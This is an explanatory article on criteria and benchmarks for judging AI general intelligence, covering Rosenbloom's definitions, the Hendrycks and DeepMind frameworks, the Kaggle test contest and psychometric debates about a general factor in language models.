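# How to Judge Whether an Artificial System Is Educated, Competent, Self-Reflective and Broadly Capable

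## What would make a machine educated, competent, self-reflective or broadly capable?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence means the ability to handle the wide range of problems that people handle, as opposed to skill at one task such as chess. Researchers disagree about which machines have it, partly because they use different criteria. Some look at how much a system knows, and others at how well it does a job, whether it can tell when it is wrong, or how many kinds of tasks it can do. A person or a machine can meet any one of these criteria and fail the rest.

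An educated person has knowledge that their society has vetted as sound, and can explain and use it. For example, a woman with a chemistry degree who bakes at weekends can explain that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide and that gluten traps the gas. When a friend's loaf fails to rise, she works out that the water was hot enough to kill the yeast. But half of her own loaves are bad because she handles the dough roughly and forgets the oven, so she is educated about bread without being a competent baker.

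Competence is reliability at a stated kind of task, by the standard of people skilled at it. An electrician who remembers no physics may wire kitchens with fewer faults than most electricians. But if he is as sure of the rare kitchen he gets wrong as he is of the others, he lacks self-reflection, the ability to monitor and correct one's own knowledge and thinking and to report on them accurately. A beginner whose Spanish is still poor may have plenty of self-reflection. She knows which tenses she has not mastered, looks them up before she sends a letter, and tells her correspondent which sentence is a guess.

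Breadth is the range of abilities in which someone reaches a stated level. A hill farmer who left school at fourteen keeps accounts, mends a pump, nurses a sick child and settles a quarrel between neighbours, all passably. An accountant or a nurse would do better in their own field. So the farmer is broad if the stated level is that of an ordinary adult, but has no breadth if it is that of a qualified professional.

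The criteria overlap slightly, since explaining a thing well is itself a skill, and self-reflection requires some knowledge or skill to reflect on. They also tend to occur together in people. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so an exam result is a fair sign of abilities the exam didn't test. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that a machine cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score can.

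### Rosenbloom's definitions

Paul Rosenbloom, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, fitted three of the four criteria into a single scheme. His *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023; "explorting" blends "exploring" and "exploiting") sets out 143 concepts and definitions, most of which depend on earlier ones.

He defines an agent as something that senses, acts, has a mind and pursues goals. Its memories are whatever in it can change over time. A rational agent chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals, and *immediate intelligence* is what the mind of such an agent produces. It concerns only the present. A chess program comes close to having it if it finds the best move in the current position and would find the same move a year later, having learned nothing in between.

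*Cumulative intelligence* is immediate intelligence plus lifelong learning. Learning turns sensations into memories, and it is lifelong when it continues for as long as the agent exists, alongside its other activities. Rosenbloom contrasts this with pretraining, in which all learning ends before the real performance begins.

*Full-spectrum intelligence* adds ten properties, which Rosenbloom chose with humans in mind. The agent must be situated in an environment that constrains it, aware, able to project possible futures, general, capable of feelings, purposeful, linguistic, collaborative, socialized and educated. He admits that any such list is "inherently ad hoc to some degree". All three levels are ideals that actual minds, including human ones, only approximate.

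In this scheme, a *general agent* can work appropriately on a broad range of goals, usually comparable to the range a human can work on. Rosenbloom does not specify how many goals make a range broad or how good the work must be.

An *educated agent* has curated memories, which are memories that a society has determined to be accurate. It does not matter whether the agent learned them or evolution or a programmer put them in. Because the standard is what a society accepts, a physician whose teachers in 1800 taught him to bleed feverish patients was an educated agent. The agent only has to possess the memories, so a student who can recite the periodic table but do nothing with it has that much education too. The everyday sense of the word is stricter, because it requires a person to explain and use what he knows. Rosenbloom argues that ignorance does not count against immediate intelligence,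 but that an ignorant agent falls short of full-spectrum intelligence.

*Self-awareness* is understanding of oneself. A model is a set of memories about something, meaning is the relationship between the model and the thing, and understanding is a sensation of that relationship. A self-aware agent must therefore be able to sense itself, its model of itself, and how the two are related. The electrician has a model of himself as a man whose wiring is sound, and on the bad kitchen he fails to notice that the model no longer fits him. Rosenbloom asks only for some minimal degree of self-awareness, since an agent need not understand everything about itself. He relates the idea to metacognition, the psychologists' word for knowledge of one's own thinking and the monitoring and control of it.

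Competence has no separate definition here. The closest concept is the rational agent, but an agent's rationality is relative to what it remembers. A navigator who steers the best course a faulty chart allows is rational even if he runs aground. To judge his competence, one would want to know how often his ships arrive compared with those of other navigators.

In 2023 Rosenbloom judged language models to be a very good, if unhumanlike, approximation to a general agent, a minimal approximation to an educated one, and almost entirely without awareness. That judgment is now dated, partly because it covered only basic models, without reinforcement learning and other additions. He said these additions might change the analysis, and current systems rely on them.

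### The term "artificial general intelligence"

The term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has two separate origins, with definitions that differ over self-reflection. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He added that they did not have to be conscious or have any other competence that their application did not strictly need, so a machine could qualify without understanding itself.

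The term's spread owes more to a book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, which presented the phrase as a name for a body of research that had none. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that the editors disliked their working title, "Real AI", and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested the phrase in reply to an email. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, quotes the book's definition, which covers systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them at their creation. The research field therefore started with a definition that required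 self-understanding as well as breadth, and a machine could meet Gubrud's definition but not this one.

The editors wanted to distinguish their subject from what they called narrow AI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the classic example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply that skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Deep Blue was competent and nothing else, which makes it a more extreme case than a savant system, which is far above people in some abilities and far below them in others.

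"General" was never meant to be absolute. Goertzel concedes that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel similarly observe that most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but far more accurate when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. If breadth is a matter of degree, a claim that a machine has it needs a standard of comparison, usually human performance.

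### How developers train a language model

Most systems that people now judge by these criteria are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of such a system into stages.

Developers first collect text and other material, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and some harmful content. They then pre-train the model, a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The network predicts each next word in the text, and when a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised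 chips. Developers don't enter facts by hand. The network learns chemistry because this helps it predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, and it learns astrology from horoscopes in the same way. Whether the result resembles Rosenbloom's educated agent depends partly on which material the developers kept.

Post-training refines this base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, from a check on whether the answer is correct. Correctness is easier to check in arithmetic than in a task such as breaking bad news to a patient, so reinforcement learning improves some abilities more than others. Developers have also trained models to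 write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These *reasoning systems* use more computing power on each question and do much better on hard problems in mathematics, coding and science.

Finally, developers build the model into a system with a chat interface, filters, web access and other tools. They call the system an agent, in a looser sense than Rosenbloom's, when it can use those tools to plan and pursue a goal with little supervision. After release, they keep it current by fine-tuning it further and connecting it to databases of recent facts. This is closer to lifelong learning than a single round of pre-training is, but the updates still come in batches.

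Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system rather than the model alone, because the whole system is what people use. They admit that, awkwardly, the same model will then seem more intelligent when it has better tools, as if a person became smarter by being handed a calculator.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a standard test for AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

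*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train on text from the internet, where popular benchmarks are published. A high score may then reflect memory rather than reasoning. When researchers gave models new questions similar to those in GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. The standard defence is a *held-out* test, whose questions the testers keep private so that nobody can train on them. This works only while the questions stay private, and many good benchmarks are fully public.

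A *human baseline* is the scores that a defined group of people get on the same tasks as the system under the same conditions, including instructions, answer format and tools. Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline. The choice of group determines what the comparison means. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Their DeepMind framework, like a scheme by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a system with people one ability at a time.

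A *percentile* places a score within such a group. If a system outscores 840 of 1,000 adults, it is at the 84th percentile. A single score might be at the 99th percentile of all adults and the 30th of mathematics graduates. A percentile also doesn't show how often the system is right. On a very hard test, where most people score close to zero, a system can reach the 95th percentile with most of its answers wrong, and that percentile would be a poor reason to call it competent.

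*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. Height can be read off a ruler, but reasoning ability cannot, and social scientists call such a quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) names the simplest mathematical treatment, the latent factor model, which in its basic form treats a system's score on a given benchmark as

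score = *λ* × *θ* + *ε*

where *θ* is the hidden ability, *λ* is how strongly that benchmark depends on it, and *ε* is everything else, from the quirks of the questions to plain luck. If several mathematics benchmarks all depend on the same *θ*, then systems that do well on one should do well on the others (*convergent validity*). The scores should also track results on unrelated tests, such as knowledge of poetry, much less closely (*discriminant validity*). If they track both equally, the benchmarks may be picking up something that helps with every test, such as skill at following instructions, and one has little ground for saying that they measure mathematics in particular.

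Validity can fail in small, easily overlooked ways. The AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems serve as an AI benchmark, bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they read offered some evidence of construct validity, and nearly all had at least one weakness. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but see a problem when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

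## How is a system compared with an educated adult?

Anyone who says that a machine has reached human-level intelligence has to say which humans and which abilities they mean. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and uses this definition to score systems from 0% to 100%. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ranking a system among a sample of ordinary adults on each ability separately, without combining the results into a total score.

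### CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for it is more than a century of scores on mental tests. Researchers give many tests to the same people and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. For instance, people who can repeat a long string of digits backwards are usually good at keeping track of a changing list, but the size of their vocabulary is a weaker guide to either skill. The researchers then use a statistical method called factor analysis to find a small set of hidden abilities that would account for the whole pattern of correlations. This is the latent factor model again, with several hidden abilities instead of one.

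The abilities form a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the bottom, such as induction (working out a rule from examples) and spatial scanning (searching a complicated scene quickly). Narrow abilities whose scores correlate make up a broad ability, such as acquired knowledge, short-term memory or skill with unfamiliar problems. Scores on the broad abilities also correlate to some extent, so Carroll put a single general ability at the top, though Horn doubted that it existed.

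In the late 1990s and the 2000s, publishers revised almost all the major one-on-one intelligence tests, and the new versions followed CHC theory openly or implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, though they also refer readers to its critics. Their co-author Kevin McGrew helped build the theory, so their assessment is not neutral. The theory describes how people differ from one another, and a machine's abilities may not fall into the same groups.

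### A score from 0% to 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from CHC theory and made each worth 10% of the total. They did not give extra weight to skill with unfamiliar problems, although it strongly predicts people's performance on other cognitive tests, because that correlation may not hold for AI systems. They had no other basis for calling one ability more important than another.

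Each ability has several parts with their own weights, and most parts come with sample questions, a pass mark or both. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth two points each. The common sense part includes questions such as whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking a loaf. To earn the two points for science, a system must score a 5, the top grade, on two of three Advanced Placement exams (physics, chemistry and biology). American secondary-school pupils take these exams for university credit, and a 5 often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or better among test takers.

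Other tasks come from clinical psychology. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning, and the test-taker has to notice and find the new one. A system that makes fewer than 15 errors in all earns one point.

To test whether a system can store new long-term memories, a tester shows it an unfamiliar 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plots. After the system has gone through 48 hours' worth of other activity, the tester starts a new session and asks about the main events and the characters' motives. Without a new session, the story might still be in the context window, the stretch of text a language model can process at once, and the system could reread it.

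The published scores cover two systems from the company OpenAI:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
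| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, working out what other people know | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
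| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks fast | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. The retrieval score did not improve, because both models still invented facts too often. To earn the points they missed, a system must give wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA set, without using the internet. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct response is that there was no such campaign.

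Both models scored zero for storage because their weights didn't change while people were using them, so nothing they read in one session was still there in the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to cover a weakness. For instance, a very long context window can stand in for long-term memory, and a search engine can make up for unreliable recall. In their view, the long window takes a lot of computation and can't hold weeks of accumulated work, and searching a database is no substitute for remembering one's own experiences. Their rules for these two abilities require testers to switch off external tools.

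Hendrycks and colleagues describe their scheme as a collection of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions or an automatic test. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best available tests, and different graders may arrive at different totals. This protects the scheme somewhat against contamination, since a grader can rephrase a question to see whether the system still answers correctly, but somebody has to regrade each new model. In August 2026 the scheme's project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a total for any later system. Both models are now superseded, so 57% is a poor guide to what a system of late 2026 would score. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, and there is no newer score to check the forecast against.

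### The DeepMind protocol

Burnell and colleagues thought that earlier schemes, including the one in *A Definition of AGI*, left out parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. The second criticism is only partly fair. Some of that paper's pass marks are human scores, such as 86% on a test of logical deduction and 85.4% on a test of understanding what other people believe. But these scores come from separate benchmarks, so no single group of people has taken the whole set.

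The DeepMind list has ten faculties, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Perception is taking in information, and generation is producing text, speech or actions. Attention is focusing on what matters, such as one voice in a noisy room. Learning is acquiring new skills or facts, and memory is keeping them. Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions. Executive functions include planning, resisting a wrong impulse and changing approach when a plan fails. Metacognition is a separate faculty. The last two faculties combine the others. Problem solving is finding solutions within a particular subject, and social cognition is interpreting social situations and responding appropriately.

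The two lists give different weight to education. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, knowledge, literacy and mathematics are three of the ten abilities, so a system that has learned only what schools teach could score 30%. Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge of the world as one part of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues don't list metacognition as an ability, and the closest they come to it is the penalty for invented facts. Speed counts for 10% of their total, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on the hardware and the network.

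Under the protocol, researchers test the system on a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues set five conditions for the tasks:

- Each task should be *targeted*, isolating one ability as far as possible. A sum hidden in three pages of difficult prose would test reading as much as arithmetic.
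- The tasks should be *held out*, so that no developer can train a system on them.
- An outside party should *independently verify* both the tasks and the results.
- The tasks should *vary in difficulty for people*, from things almost anyone can do to things that few can. Some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI systems, and a test made only of hard questions would miss those weaknesses.
- The tasks should *vary in structure and format*, mixing multiple-choice with open questions, text with images, and single steps with long sequences. Quirks of format can raise or lower scores for people and machines alike.

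Burnell and colleagues test whole systems with their built-in tools, so in the second stage the people they are compared with may need the same tools. If a system can search the internet during a history test, its score reflects its ability to search much more than its memory. Burnell and colleagues think researchers will have to settle such matters test by test. A system that keeps notes about its users between sessions might therefore score zero for storage under one scheme and do well on memory under the other.

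Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a profile. The first is the quality of the tasks, since a badly worded prompt or too narrow a range of tasks makes the result less informative. The second is construct validity, which suffers if the tasks fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to measure or if the system has seen them in training. The third is randomness in the system, which can give very different answers when it repeats a task, especially a long one with many steps.

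There is also uncertainty from the choice of people. Suppose a system takes a test of attention and outscores 130 of 200 adults. It is at the 65th percentile of that group, but another 200 adults would give a slightly different figure. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin is 1.96 × 3.4, or about 7 points. The system's real position among adults is therefore probably somewhere between the 58th and the 72nd percentile. With 2,000 adults the margin would shrink to about 2 points.

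This calculation leaves out the system's own randomness. If the system got 41 of 60 questions right on that test, it might get 38 right the second time. If 24 of the 130 adults it had beaten scored 38, 39 or 40, it would then outscore only 106 of the 200 and drop to the 53rd percentile.

Such margins matter most for claims that a system is above the human median on everything. Suppose a system is really at the 55th percentile on all ten faculties, and researchers compare it with a new sample of 200 adults for each one. It will score above the sample median on any single faculty about nine times in ten, but on all ten faculties less than half the time.

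Researchers could combine the task scores within a faculty by adding them up, but Burnell and colleagues think item response theory might work better. In this theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on both the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, so a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. The only profiles in their paper are of three hypothetical systems. One has serious weaknesses, one scores above the human median on every faculty, and one scores above the best person in the sample on every faculty.

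### Which adult?

The two teams compare systems with different people. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas they test, which is more than having a college degree. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults and require only upper secondary schooling, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want a wide sample to see the full range of human ability, but they require this much schooling because many real situations call for knowledge and skills that people develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education.

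Few people would score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. A successful lawyer who gave up mathematics at eighteen, before reaching calculus, can do arithmetic and simple algebra, geometry and probability, which would earn her five of the ten points for mathematics. The other five require competition-level algebra and geometry, undergraduate probability, and calculus up to functions of several variables. The scheme tests induction with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. A system gets no marks below the 50th percentile of people, half marks between the 50th and the 90th, and full marks only from the 90th. About nine people in ten would therefore lose points on induction alone.

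The standard is much lower elsewhere in the same scheme. In one task, the system has a minute to list uses for a pencil and passes if it does as well as a typical well-educated adult. So "well-educated adult" means someone near the top of the population in one part of the test and someone in the middle in another. The standard is also somewhat American, as Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge. The sample questions are in English, and those on culture include naming the president of the United States and giving the next word of "White Christmas".

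For school subjects, the DeepMind comparison sets a lower bar. Many adults who passed chemistry in school have forgotten how to work out the shape of a molecule. A system could therefore outscore 90% of a representative sample of adults on a chemistry test and still fall well short of the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam.

On easy tasks, ranking a system against people can become the harsher method. If 180 of 200 adults get everything right on a test of 20 simple questions about everyday objects, a system that misses one question scores 95% but has outscored at most 20 people, so it is at the 10th percentile or lower. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who set a pass mark of 85% for one of their tests of everyday physical knowledge, the same system would pass. Ranking is also harsher for many of the skills that adults rely on in daily life, because almost everybody is almost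 perfect at them.

The sample's schooling also affects the comparison. The DeepMind sample includes only adults who finished upper secondary school, so a system has to score higher to match it than to match a sample of all adults, at least on tasks that schooling helps with. The difference would be large in a country where many people leave school early, so the same system might rank higher against a sample from one country than against a sample from another.

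Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it is still a minority. The standard is therefore higher than an ordinary member of the sample, who is weak in a few faculties, would meet.

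### DeepMind's contest for new tests

Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that they did not have the tests to carry out their protocol, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. So when they published the framework, they also announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries were open from March 17 to April 16, 2026. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries on each faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

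The contest was open to the public because AI researchers know only a small part of what people want AI to do. Kang and Aaron (2026), two Kaggle employees, gave an example in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, a talk they gave while the contest was running. A Turkish engineer with 20 years' experience in wastewater treatment had seen fatal accidents in his country after people ignored safety rules, and he used his professional knowledge to build a benchmark that tests whether AI could help prevent them. Nicholas Kang, Kaggle's product manager for benchmarks, added that judging how original an entry is still takes human experts, and that getting them to agree also takes work.

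*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry that tested planning through staff rotas. A program generates scheduling problems with between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill, and optimisation software calculates the best possible rota for each. A model's score, from 0 to 100, depends on how close it comes to that optimum. The models averaged 81.5 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The best model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 100 on the small problems and 53.8 on the large ones. These scores show the problem sizes at which each model's planning breaks down, but not how it compares with adults. To make that comparison, as the DeepMind protocol requires, somebody would have to give the same problems to a few hundred people.

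The results came out on June 1, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a website about building software without code. It reports that one of the four main prizes went to Eros GenAI's GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, accused another prizewinner of submitting obviously AI-written text. The article doesn't identify or examine that entry, so it's hard to tell whether the accusation was fair.

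*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, written by one of Turn Bench's two makers, describes the benchmark, which won a prize for executive functions. Its simple turn-based games change the conditions for winning partway through. In the farm games, a player can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. In one of these games, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake but kept building. In the battle games, which were harder for the models, the player has to find out which creatures beat which. One model found a good match on its third turn, then used up turns retesting worse ones. All five people who tried these games found them quite trivial.

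Burnell and colleagues wanted tasks like this one, which are easy for people and hard for some machines. But five testers are far too few for a human baseline, because each one accounts for 20 percentile points, and the makers did not choose them to represent any population. The author also points out that each model's score depends partly on how well the prompt brings out its ability, and that skill at these games may not carry over to real work. In the author's view, a good test should either closely match the work people will use the system for or give stable results when the wording and setting change, and Turn Bench does neither.

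Later in the year, DeepMind returned to Kaggle to look for more tasks that people find easy. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the new benchmark came out on November 24 with 544 prompts and tests whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time. It is separate from the March contest and has its own three-week contest, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that the leading models still fail.

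## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in a machine?

Both schemes rely on tests that psychologists and teachers designed for people. The main objection is that these tests work only because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Suppose a psychologist gives a job applicant an hour of Raven's pattern puzzles. The job doesn't involve such puzzles, but people who solve them well also tend to learn new software quickly and follow complicated instructions, so a few tasks can stand for many. A machine's abilities need not be related in this way. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any applicant, but it can't write a letter.

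### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this link with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they are unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation across a wide range of human cognitive tests as about 0.45 to 0.50. At 0.45, people at the 98th percentile on one test would typically be around the 82nd on another.

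Spearman proposed that a single hidden ability lay behind the pattern. Psychologists call it *g*, for general intelligence, and it is the ability at the top of Carroll's hierarchy. They describe its strength as the share of all the differences in scores that one factor accounts for. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, that share is roughly

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

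If every pair of twelve tests has a correlation of 0.45, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.45) / 12, or about 50%, of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 1/12, or about 8%. In human studies the share is usually 40% to 50%, and the rest comes from narrower abilities and luck.

Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes two meanings. *Psychometric g* is the statistical pattern, which is well established. When researchers build different sets of tests independently, the *g* scores from one set correlate above 0.95 with those from another, and these scores predict job performance, schooling and health. *Psychological g* would be a real capacity that causes the pattern, such as the speed or efficiency of a person's brain.

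Many researchers doubt that any such capacity exists. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a large number of small mental processes and any two tests happened to share some of them. Another theory is that abilities help each other to grow. A child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. All these explanations depend on features of human brains or human development, so they give no reason to expect the same pattern in a machine, and researchers have to measure whether it appears there.

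### The search for a general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as if they were people sitting a set of exams. The published version of their study uses scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed models that were slight variations of others, which reduced the sample from 3,862 to 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, knowledge of particular subjects, reading and writing, and mathematics. In HellaSwag, one of the reasoning tests, the model is given the start of a scene, such as a dog running around to avoid a bath, and must choose the most plausible of four continuations.

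They found strong evidence of positive correlations across the tests, and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the differences between models, more than *g* does in people. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) scored higher on this factor, though each further increase in size helped less. Almost all of these models are now obsolete, but newer data give a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the differences between 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

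Krakauer looked at how the pattern changed over time, using 39 models that developers released between February 2019 and December 2025. The data are patchy, since only 42% of the possible scores on the 14 benchmarks were available. Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. Krakauer then split the models into four periods and compared their scores on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding:

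| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The drop in the last row coincides with the arrival of reasoning systems. Krakauer suggests that these systems gained more on problems that need a long search for the answer than on problems that need broad recall. If so, the general factor weakened as developers began to train for particular abilities. But the last row contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. With so few models, even random scores would usually produce a first factor that explains more than half of the variance.

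The large general factor in models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation almost disappears. Models also have something like an age. Krakauer notes that early ones are bad at everything and late ones good at everything. Their developers also train them on overlapping text from the internet and tune them to do well on known benchmarks. On Krakauer's general scale from 0 to 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 14, GPT-4 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100, the order in which OpenAI released them. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Researchers would need many models of similar date and size to do the same, and Krakauer's periods are only a rough step in that direction.

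Ilić and Gignac used short written questions, and Krakauer's main benchmarks are written questions and coding problems, so it isn't surprising that a model good at one of these tests is good at another. Neither set includes a task such as remembering a story for two days. A general factor in written tests doesn't rule out gaps elsewhere, such as GPT-5's zero for storing new memories.

Even a perfect general factor among models would only describe how models rank against one another. If models that were better at mathematics were always better at noticing sarcasm, the best model at mathematics would also be the best at noticing sarcasm, but it might still be worse at it than most people. Interpreting a model's mathematics score the way we interpret a person's would require evidence that the two abilities are related in the same way, and at the same levels, in models and people. None of these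 three analyses included people.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has picked up in training. They also mention a proposal by Gignac and a colleague to use the term AGI for the positive correlations, since people have general intelligence at every level of ability. Under that definition, a weak model could belong to a generally intelligent population. The definition is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a machine can do what an educated adult can.

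### A claim that human tests and machines are incompatible

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Mohan Reddy of Stanford University argues that the CHC framework fails completely when testers apply it to language models. Reddy reports 1,800 answers to questions on four CHC abilities: reasoning, general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. The paper lists nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice and gives results for only eight models.

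Reddy marked every answer twice, first by giving a point only if it was identical to the expected answer, and then by using a language model that gave credit for the right idea, however long the answer was. Reddy also converted the models' raw scores into IQs with the standard formula, in which 100 is the human average and 15 points is one standard deviation.

The models' IQs ranged from 85.0 to 121.4. The correlation between the judge's marks and the exact-matching marks was only 0.175, so either one accounted for about 3% of the variation in the other. In mathematics, GPT-5 scored 97% according to the judge and 28% by exact matching. In general knowledge, every model scored 100% by exact matching but between 25% and 62% according to the judge. Reddy concludes that human cognitive frameworks are "fundamentally incompatible" with language models.

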